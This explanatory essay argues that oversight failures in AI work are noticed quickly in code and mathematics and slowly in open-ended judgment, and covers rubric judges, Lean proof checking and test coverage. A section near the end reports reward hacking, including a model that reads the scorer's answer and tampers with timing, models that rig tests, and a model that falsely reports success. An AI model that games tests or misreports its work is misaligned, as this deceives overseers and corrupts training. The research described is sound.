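# Why oversight failures are noticed quickly in code and mathematics and slowly in open-ended judgment

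## What is an oversight failure, and what does it take to notice one?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means judging whether an AI model's output is acceptable. It happens both during training and after release. During training, a company scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scored well, a process called reinforcement learning. After release, the model's work is checked before others rely on it. For example, a programmer reads code the model wrote, or a doctor re-examines a scan it flagged. The judge, or overseer, can be a person, a second AI system or an automatic procedure such as a set of software tests.

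An oversight failure is a wrong verdict by an overseer. Accepting a bad output does the most harm, since rejecting good work wastes effort but lets nothing bad through. How long a failure takes to notice depends heavily on the kind of work. If an overseer approves a broken program, it may crash the same afternoon. If an overseer approves a bad business strategy, the company may do poorly three years later for many intertwined reasons, or do well despite the strategy. A failure is loud when something other than the overseer soon contradicts the verdict, and quiet when the contradiction comes late or never. Failures tend to be loud in code and mathematics and quiet in advice, strategy, writing and ethics, where an overseer can approve many bad outputs for years without a recorded error.

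### How people and machines check AI output

The most direct method is to ask people. Anthropic finds workers through data-work platforms to help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour), according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. In preference selection, a worker typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer turns many such choices into a score that the model is trained to raise. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset for comparing methods of judging quality, describes preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria with points attached) as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no automatic check exists.

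A language model can do the judging too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists two usual formats, in which the judge either gives a single output a numerical score or compares two outputs. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe scoring with a rubric. The AI judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication, and minus 4 for making up a dose. An answer that recommends urgent care but makes up a dose, without asking about medication, earns (5 − 4)/8, or about 0.13. If the judge overlooks the made-up dose, the same answer earns 5/8, or about 0.63, and training pushes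 the model towards more answers like it.

Developers can often score answers in mathematics and programming without relying on judgment. A script compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code returns the expected results.

Once models are in use, there are too few people to review their work. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey replies at a large software company and found that AI-assisted authoring adds to reviewers' burden, partly because of the number and size of pull requests (proposed sets of changes awaiting approval). Using AI to review code was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering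 leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A seller of AI code review sponsored the survey, so its figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with MIT Sloan's observation that people cannot realistically audit so much code line by line and that it often ships anyway.

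### Erring, accepting and finding out

Discussions of AI failures often conflate three events: a model errs, an overseer accepts the error, and someone later discovers it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example that helps distinguish them. An AI tool examines head CT scans for bleeding, a radiologist reviews what it flags, and a senior radiologist audits diagnoses. If the tool misses a bleed, only the model has erred. If the radiologist then looks at the scan and agrees that it is clear, oversight has failed. The failure is discovered if the audit, or the patient's return to the emergency room, shows that there was a bleed. This third event, discovery, is the one that differs greatly between computer programs and ethical advice.

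Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection. The signals are inaccurate and unfair outputs, which the overseer either detects or misses. This separates the system's error rate from the overseer's miss rate. If a model is wrong on 20% of its outputs and the overseer misses half of the wrong ones, then 10% of all outputs are wrong and get through. Neither rate determines how many of those errors anyone later discovers.

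Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. They propose judging its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is sensible, but it works only if somebody notices and records the harms. Otherwise, an overseer who approves everything looks much like one who has prevented every harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people bear responsibility but lack the power to prevent harm. The illusion lasts longer when failures go unnoticed.

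The ground truth is whether an output is in fact right, regardless of who judges it. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI at hard tasks, describes the overseer's job as giving yes-or-no verdicts without access to the ground truth. The overseer relies on proxies, such as the outcome (for example, what happens when the code is run) or a label from a better-qualified person. Leike expects both to run out, because at some point there will be nobody more expert to hire, and because some outcomes should not be tested, such as whether an agent's actions end up harming a human.

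An independent check provides evidence about an output without relying on the overseer's judgment. A second opinion is usually a weaker check. Plesner and colleagues rated AI judges by their agreement with three stronger reference models. Two human experts reviewed 50 of one reference model's verdicts and found no errors, but Plesner and colleagues caution that agreement with the references is not correctness, since the judges may share biases. Agreement also did not reliably identify the judge that trained the best model. One small model scored 0.46 on a set of health questions after training with one judge, and 0.37 after training with another that agreed more with the references. The reference models also supplied those scores, so the experiment never measured performance against the ground truth.

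### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike also coined the usual terms for these kinds of work, "crisp" and "fuzzy". *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses them for the two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part essay on measuring what AI can do, gives two reasons a task can be fuzzy. Its goal may be unclear, or success may be hard to check even when the goal is clear. The essay adds that standard tests of AI contain too few fuzzy tasks, because tasks that are hard to grade are seldom included.

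Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can recognize a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2025) reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year of research, and guessed that a model's reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have labels. If so, the tasks on which researchers can measure an overseer's performance may not be representative of the tasks that worry them.

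Crisp tasks mostly fail loudly and fuzzy ones quietly, but there are exceptions, because crispness concerns how easily someone can judge an output and loudness concerns what happens after that judgment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) gives the example of a document on company culture. Nobody can say very precisely what makes one good, though its effect may eventually show up in profit. Similarly, a research idea that experts cannot assess in isolation may lead to a measurable gain, or to none. Conversely, a program that gets a sum slightly wrong can run for years without anyone noticing if nobody has reason to check the total.

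### The recorded failure rate

Two numbers are enough for a simple model. Let *a* be the share of all outputs that are wrong and that the overseer accepts. Let *d* be the chance that something other than the overseer contradicts such a verdict within the period under study, which might be a month or a year. Then

recorded failure rate = *a* × *d*.

In an example with invented figures, an overseer judges 1,000 outputs, and 10% of them are wrong and get through, which makes 100 oversight failures. If *d* is 0.8, as it might be for code that people run every day, the record will contain 100 × 0.8 = 80 of those failures on average, and 20 will stay hidden. If *d* is 0.02, as it might be for strategic advice, the record will contain 100 × 0.02 = 2 on average, and 98 will stay hidden. The overseer is equally bad in both cases, but a manager who sees 80 failures will investigate, while one who sees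 2 may well give the overseer more work.

The record alone does not show which of the two numbers is small. Eight recorded failures per 1,000 outputs would be expected from an overseer with *a* = 1% where *d* is 0.8, but also from one with *a* = 40% where *d* is 0.02.

### What an absence of complaints proves

If 100 outputs pass without a complaint, how strongly does this suggest that the overseer is good? Suppose a good overseer has *a* = 1% and a bad one has *a* = 10%. (If the model is wrong on a fifth of its outputs, the good overseer misses one wrong output in twenty and the bad one misses half.) Each output leads to a complaint with probability *a* × *d*, so the chance of no complaints over 100 outputs is (1 − *a* × *d*)¹⁰⁰.

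| Chance of contradiction (*d*) | Overseer | Chance of a complaint per output | Chance of no complaint in 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | good (*a* = 1%) | 0.008 | 0.992^100 ≈ 0.448 |
| 0.8 | bad (*a* = 10%) | 0.08 | 0.92^100 ≈ 0.00024 |
| 0.02 | good (*a* = 1%) | 0.0002 | 0.9998^100 ≈ 0.980 |
| 0.02 | bad (*a* = 10%) | 0.002 | 0.998^100 ≈ 0.819 |

The weight of the evidence is the ratio of the two overseers' chances of receiving no complaints. With *d* = 0.8, the ratio is 0.448 / 0.00024, or about 1,900 to 1 in favour of the good overseer. Someone who started out undecided between the two would now be more than 99.9% sure of having the good one. With *d* = 0.02, the ratio is 0.980 / 0.819, or about 1.2 to 1, and the same person would be about 55% sure. At *d* = 0.02, roughly 4,200 outputs without a complaint would give as much assurance as 100 do at *d* = 0.8.

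The calculation overstates how much a lack of complaints tells us. It treats errors as independent, but an overseer with a blind spot may pass the same mistake repeatedly, in which case a hundred outputs provide less evidence than the calculation assumes. It also gives both overseers the same *d*. If the bad overseer mainly lets through plausible mistakes, other people may overlook them too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval pushes models towards such mistakes. If *d* is 0.8 for the good overseer's mistakes and 0.08 for the bad one's, both produce 0.008 complaints per output, and a lack of complaints doesn't help tell them apart.

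To test an overseer without waiting for complaints, Leike proposes adding a flaw to an output and seeing whether the overseer prefers the original. Leike concedes, however, that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

### What makes a discovery likely

The value of *d* depends on four conditions, and the first is that an independent check exists. Running a program provides one, and so does Lean, a formal proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Checks like these, along with the answer keys and ample test cases that Wei describes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, are most of the reason people notice mistakes in code and mathematics. Errors still survive when no test covers the fault or when the proof establishes something other than the theorem people had in mind.

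The check also has to produce a result in time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and Bowkis and colleagues recall that it took the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to make them give it up. Over the century *d* was high, but in most single years it was close to zero. Sometimes a quick, direct test exists but is too dangerous to run. In Griffin's example, the full trial of a drug is very informative, but if the drug fails, the patient is already dead. With strategy, the problem is usually that the results arrive years after the approval.

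Someone must then be able to trace the bad result back to the verdict. This can easily fail in medicine, even though the facts are physical and the stakes are high. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a patient with a wrong diagnosis may never receive the right one, and if another doctor does find it, the doctor who made the mistake may not hear about it. Physicians often learn how their diagnoses turned out by accident, from a malpractice subpoena or a chance meeting with a colleague. A companion review adds that researchers believe missing feedback contributes to overconfidence. In *Understanding the roles of three academic communities*, an interview study about diagnosis, one participant recalled research in which harm from diagnostic errors often appeared in patient safety reports but was not consistently attributed to the diagnosis. The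 effects of advice are harder to trace than those of a diagnosis, because the person who took the advice and the people around them also did many other things that could have affected the result.

Finally, people have to agree on what counts as wrong. Two readers who disagree about whether an essay is fair, or whether moral advice was sound, can see the same events follow and still disagree about whether the overseer should have approved it. This is the particular difficulty with writing and ethics, and more time and better records won't remove it.

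A discovery needs all four conditions, so *d* is the product of their probabilities, each taken given that the earlier conditions hold. If each probability is 0.95, again an invented number, *d* is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Lowering just one of them to 0.05 reduces *d* to about 0.04. A failure in code can therefore go unnoticed because one condition is missing, for instance when the tests never run the faulty line. An unnoticed failure of judgment can likewise be noticed once an audit or a lawsuit supplies the missing condition.

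## Why do mistakes in code and mathematics usually show themselves?

When an overseer misses an error in code or mathematics, there are soon other chances to catch it, none of which require the overseer to change their mind. Someone runs the program, or a proof checker goes through the argument. Failing that, other work that relies on the result goes wrong, or a stranger points out the mistake and everyone who understands the subject agrees.

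### Running the program

Suppose an AI model is adding a feature to an online shop's Java code that shows each customer their average delivery time, and its work goes through the usual checks. The model's first attempt stores the number of orders as text and then tries to divide by it. Java doesn't allow a number to be divided by text, so the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, stops with an error message and a line number. The second attempt compiles but divides orders by days instead of days by orders. One of the shop's unit tests has a customer whose four orders took 12 days in total, so the answer should be 3. The program calculates 4 / 12, which Java rounds down to 0 because both are whole numbers, and the test fails. The third attempt passes every test, and a human reviewer approves it.

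The reviewer has missed that a customer who has just opened an account has no orders, and no test covers that case. The shop first releases the change to 1% of its customers, a common precaution. Within minutes a new customer opens the page, the program divides by zero, and the page fails to load. An automatic crash report records the type of error, the file and line where it occurred, and the chain of function calls that led to it.

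An error report sometimes points to the faulty line, but often it points only to where the damage surfaced, and engineers have to work out which change caused it. They can search the version history, an ordered record of every change, which most teams keep with a tool called Git. If last month's version works, today's fails, and there are 1,000 changes in between, the engineers test the version halfway along. If that version fails, the fault entered in the earlier half; otherwise it entered in the later half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so a search through *n* changes takes about log₂ *n* tests. Ten are enough here, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Git can run the search automatically if the engineers supply a script that reproduces the failure, though a fault that appears only intermittently can send the search into the wrong half. The search ends with a single change, its author and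 its date, and the team's review system usually shows who approved it.

Many teams run the compiler and the tests before anyone reviews the code, so the first two faults never reach the overseer. The division by zero did reach the overseer, and customers exposed it the same day. If a staged release exposes half of the faults that reviewers let through, and a month of full use exposes 60% of the rest, then *d* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, the value in the earlier examples. The program would have divided by zero no matter who had approved it, even if the approver had been the AI agent that wrote it. In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents reported that AI agents approved code they had written themselves.

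A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, including those that never come up when the program is run. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the Lean language. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean stores a proof as one large expression built from smaller proofs. A small program called the kernel works out what each piece proves and checks that the pieces fit together. Suppose *p* is a proof that a number *n* is divisible by 4, and *t* is the theorem that every number divisible by 4 is even. Then "*t* applied to *p*" is a proof that *n* is even. The kernel looks up what *t* requires, compares it with what *p* proves, and accepts the step because the two match. If *p* only proves that *n* is divisible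 by 3, the comparison fails and the kernel rejects the proof. *What is the kernel?*, part of a guide to writing your own checker, lists the core operations as working out the type of an expression (in effect, what it proves), simplifying expressions by calculation, and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition.

Most of Lean lies outside the kernel. People write proofs using tactics, which are small programs that search for the next steps, and AI models now write very long proofs on their own. Any of these may contain bugs or bad ideas, but the kernel still checks whatever they produce, so, as the Lean manual points out, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. Logicians call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. Someone checking a proof can rely on the kernel alone and ignore how anyone found the proof, much as someone who can't solve a sudoku can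 still confirm that every row contains nine different digits.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 show how far this reliance can go. Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The determinant can be calculated using only additions and multiplications, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's width *n*. VP ≠ VNP means that no such method exists for the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains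 that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least 2^(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some constant *k*. As *n* grows, this eventually exceeds *n*³, *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of *n*.

On 23 November, Anthropic released its proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's was a 70-page paper with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, and its repository stated that no human mathematician had yet checked it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. By the next day, the complexity theorist Fortnow was calling it the field's most important result of the year so far. Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, admitted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he understood little of either proof so far, but wrote that the Lean versions certify them to a standard well beyond what a journal would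 normally require. He had already raised his confidence in the related conjecture P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, from 95% to 96%. Specialists would ordinarily have waited months for referees to review a paper like this before treating it as settled.

A month earlier, Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had tried to read OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, a problem she had worked on for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the verdict that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. An expert referee relying on reading alone would have had to send it back, but Aaronson was "pretty sure" it was a proof because it came with a Lean certificate.

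The reader of a checked proof still has to trust a few things: the logic, the kernel, and the match between the formal statement and the theorem people have in mind. The Lean manual recommends stricter precautions for proofs that may be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. A trusted person writes down the statement separately, a sandbox isolates the submitted code, and several independently written kernels check the result. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with its own consistency proof and checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by the kernel's creator, describes how mathematicians used it that November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026,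 *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Bugs in the checkers can also surface quickly. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), someone published a false proof in July 2026 that exploited a flaw in the kernel. Another user isolated the flaw three days later, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

Until recently, hardly any mathematics was checked this way, because people had to translate each proof by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalising the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 an AI system at Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Checking those lines took no judgment about number theory, but it did take a powerful computer.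 Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, ran out of memory trying to compile the code and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% of them with some Lean code, and that three had been retracted by 12 November because of a sign error. All three were among the papers without Lean code, but this isn't strong evidence of the proof checker's value. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three retractions distributed at random would all fall in that group with probability 0.55³, or about one in six. The speed of detection is more informative, since specialists found the error within about five weeks without a formal check.

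### What a wrong result breaks

Programmers and mathematicians build on earlier results. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, and later proofs can cite any of them. If an earlier result is faulty, whatever someone builds on it tends to fail, regardless of the original approval.

Suppose an overseer approves a model's claim that 8,633 is prime, and a programmer uses the number to build a simple cipher. To encrypt a number, the program cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8,633. To decrypt, it raises the result to the power 5,755 and takes the remainder again. Because 3 × 5,755 is one more than a multiple of 8,632, a theorem of Fermat's would guarantee that decryption recovers the original number if 8,633 were prime. But when the programmer tests the cipher on 2, it encrypts to 8 and decrypts to 6,472 instead of 2, so the programmer can see that something is wrong.

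The cipher visibly fails at the first trial, and the programmer will eventually question whether 8,633 is prime. Once someone suggests the factors 89 and 97, a single multiplication (89 × 97 = 8,633) shows that it is not. Finding those factors by trial takes up to 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89. For large numbers, the gap between finding factors and checking them becomes enormous. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from it is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second.

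Suppose an AI company announces that its model has found the two prime factors of a very large number from a public factoring challenge. Anyone with a laptop can multiply the factors and compare the product with the published number, without trusting the company or its model. If an overseer had approved a wrong pair, people would discover the error soon after the announcement.

Other answers can be checked by substituting them into the problem. If a model proposes *y* = e^(2*x*) as a solution to *y*′ = 2*y*, differentiating gives 2e^(2*x*), which is 2*y*, so the solution is correct however the model found it. Claims that something does not exist are harder to check, as Cook notes, because a failed search may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. VP ≠ VNP is such a claim, since it rules out every efficient method for computing the permanent, including those nobody has thought of. There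 is no answer to substitute, so the Lean proof serves as the certificate, roughly as the factors 89 and 97 certify that 8,633 is not prime.

### Answers that one person can demonstrate to another

Once someone has noticed an error, other people have to accept that it is one. Mathematicians seldom argue for long about whether 89 × 97 is 8,633. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions under which a group can establish a correct answer in this way:

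1. The members share a conceptual system, such as the rules of arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem.
3. Members who are wrong can recognize the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. Members who are right have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer to the others.

Laughlin and Ellis had groups work on mathematical problems and compared their answers with those of individual members. The results fitted a pattern called "truth wins", in which one member with the right answer is enough to persuade the group. Suppose each of five people has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. If truth wins, the group succeeds whenever at least one of them does, with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the group follows the majority, at least three must be right, and the probability falls to about 16%.

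The experiments measured what groups concluded, but not how the correct member persuaded the rest. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, agree that groups do best on problems with demonstrably correct solutions, but point out that few studies have directly observed the discussions, so it is unclear how much members demonstrate their solutions. Some members may defer to whoever seems confident. Either way, if the result carries over from small groups to a profession, any single person who can show that an overseer's verdict in mathematics is wrong could overturn it.

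The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, wrote that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made good progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, recast this as a claim that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, as The Decoder explained.

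The correction came quickly. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) dates the blunder to the weekend of 18 and 19 October. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) covered both the claim and Bloom's reply on the Monday, and Weil's post was gone by the Wednesday, when Olson's column appeared. All four of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions held. Mathematicians agree on what counts as having already solved a problem, the papers were available, anyone in the field could recognize them as solutions, and Bloom had both the knowledge and a strong motive to speak up. It also helped that a senior executive had made the claim in public about famous problems. Far fewer readers would have been able to challenge a false claim of novelty about an obscure lemma.

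The episode contains a second, less noticeable error. Bloom began the catalogue in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, so the site may have listed some of those problems as open for as long as two years when their solutions were already in the literature. The labels were easy to correct once someone had the right papers, but nobody did until GPT-5 searched for them.

### Easy to check and likely to be discovered

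Jason Wei's "verifier's law", proposed in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to perform it. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties. The table applies them to a claim about the factors of a number and to a proposed new diet, which is one of Wei's examples of something hard to verify.

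| Property | What it requires | Factors of a large number | A new diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since people weigh health outcomes differently |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Yes | No, a trial takes years |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Hardly, since each diet needs its own participants |
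| Low noise | The result of the check closely tracks quality | Yes | No, health depends on much besides diet |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions by quality | No, a pair of factors is right or wrong | Partly, for instance by average blood pressure |

The fifth property matters for training, where a model learns more from a graded score than from a long run of failures, but it has little effect on whether someone discovers an error. The first four matter for discovery, but they only describe what happens when somebody runs a check. They don't cover whether anybody runs one, or whether anyone traces a bad result to the person or system that approved the work.

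So a task can be hard to check and still have a high *d*. Suppose a fault crashes a program at random, once in every 100,000 requests. A tester who sends 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it. If the same program runs in a service that handles 10 million requests a day, it will crash about 100 times on the first day. In contrast, someone with the right paper could quickly check an out-of-date label on Bloom's site, but *d* was low because no one had looked.

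Usually, though, the two go together, because people run easy checks more often. A software team can rerun thousands of tests after every change with almost no effort, whereas nobody repeats a two-year diet trial each time a nutritionist revises a recommendation. If Wei is right, models will also improve fastest on tasks with easy, reliable checks, which are mostly the tasks where an overseer's mistakes are noticed anyway.

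### How cheating on coding tasks came to light

When a model is trained on automatic tests, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour makes the tests pass. That includes reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the tests' designers wanted. Researchers have learned a good deal about reward hacking in code because it leaves evidence in the code.

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, described several cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. Its submission searched through the scoring program's chain of function calls, found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also interfered with the scorer's timing, so the program appeared to run extremely fast. METR counted reward hacking in 39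 of 128 runs by o3 on one set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR noted that the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

The scorer had accepted these submissions, so this was a failure of automatic oversight. The program text provided independent evidence of it. A line of code that fetches the scorer's own answer has no innocent explanation, and any competent programmer who sees it will agree. But someone still has to look for such a line, and nobody can read every run by hand.

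Researchers can detect cheating with much less reading by setting tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) does this by altering the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the written instructions. In a simple example, the instructions describe a function that adds two numbers, but a test passes only if the function returns 5 for 2 + 2. A correct function returns 4 and fails, so a model can pass only by adding a special case for that input, rewriting the test, or getting around it some other way. Any pass therefore proves that the model departed from its instructions, and researchers can measure the rate of cheating by counting passes.

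When a model passes a test that contradicts its instructions, the pass alone does not show why the model departed from them. A programmer in the same position might reasonably conclude that the instructions were out of date. Researchers can largely remove that excuse by telling the model that the instructions take priority and that it should stop and report any conflict.

Bowkis and colleagues, drawing on documents from the two developers, report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 lies about having completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because the first counts attempts to get past the tests and the second counts false reports about the outcome. A model could do one without the other, for example by rigging a test and openly saying so, or by leaving the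 tests alone and claiming success anyway.

Comparable cheating against Lean has been much rarer. As of December 2026, Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This is one specialist's experience, and such attempts might be hard to spot. But Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, whereas a model can pass a test suite by handling only the few inputs the suite checks.

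The rates on impossible tasks also don't carry over to everyday programming. Bowkis and colleagues observe that cheating and false reporting appear to get worse as tasks get harder, and impossible tasks are the extreme case. An honest program can pass an ordinary task, so someone has to read the code to learn how the model passed.

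## When does code pass its tests and still do the wrong thing?

Incorrect code can pass its tests without any cheating, because the tests cover only some of the inputs the program has to handle.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value when the numbers are in order. The model's function sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. A test gives it [3, 1, 2] and expects 2, and the function passes. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3, which is wrong. A list with an even number of items has two middle values, here 2 and 3, and the median is their average, 2.5, but the function always returns the upper one. It would still pass any number of tests on lists with an odd number of items, or on even-length lists whose two middle values are equal, such as [1, 2, 2, 9].

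Tests can rarely cover every possible input. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

### How a bug survives testing

If a bug affects a share *q* of inputs, one randomly chosen test misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *N* independent tests all miss it with probability

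(1 − *q*)^*N*.

A bug that affects one input in a thousand (*q* = 0.001) goes undetected in 100 random tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes roughly 3,000 tests.

Random tests would be much more likely to catch the bug in the median function. About half of all random lists have an even number of items, so the chance that ten of them would all miss the bug is about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰). But programmers usually test a few cases they happen to think of. Someone who forgot about even-length lists when writing the function will probably forget them again when writing the tests, and then a hundred tests may be little better than one.

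Some bugs are too rare for random testing to catch reliably. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes translating a function from C to Python. The function adds 1 to a number. In C, adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer can hold has no defined result, so the program might crash or jump to a negative number. Python produces a larger number. None of the leading models caught the difference. With 32-bit integers, it affects one input in about 4.3 billion, so even a billion random tests would miss it about 79% of the time. Trail of Bits also points out that an exact translation requires knowing how the original programmer expected the C version to behave, which the code may not reveal.

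### Is checking easier than doing?

Checking a solution is sometimes far harder than finding one. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, because one line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. People often assume that checking is easier, and the usual examples, such as sudoku, belong to a class of problems called NP. Computer scientists define NP by the fact that someone can quickly check a correct answer, so these examples are weak evidence about problems in general.

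The obvious objection is that reviewers don't have to judge every possible program. They can send back code they can't follow and ask for something simpler. Everyday tasks also seem easier to check than the halting problem. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei observes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check whether it is working.

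The disagreement is largely about what the checker has to establish. A critic can show that a program is faulty with one failing input, which anyone else can test, but showing that the program is correct requires ruling out failure on every input. Opening a few pages of a new website shows that those pages load, but not that strangers are unable to read each other's private messages. An overseer who approves a program is vouching for all of it, so being able to confirm faults easily helps only partly. A second model can search for faults, and the overseer can confirm each one it reports, but an unsuccessful search proves little, for the reason Cook gives.

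Models that are good at writing code are not always good at writing tests for it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had 15 models do both on 17 engineering problems. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer, with correct code in 87.1% of attempts, but on average only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones the researchers had prepared. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct code in 54.1% of attempts but scored 74.3% on the same measure of test quality. The coding and testing scores measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that testing is harder than programming. But an organisation that chooses an AI tester by its programming ability could easily choose the wrong model.

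### Someone has to know the right answer

To write the test for [3, 1, 2], the programmer had to know that the median is 2. Software engineers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem, which the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker examined in 1982. For some programs, nobody knows the right output, or working it out takes too much effort. This is common because people often write programs to calculate things they can't calculate by hand.

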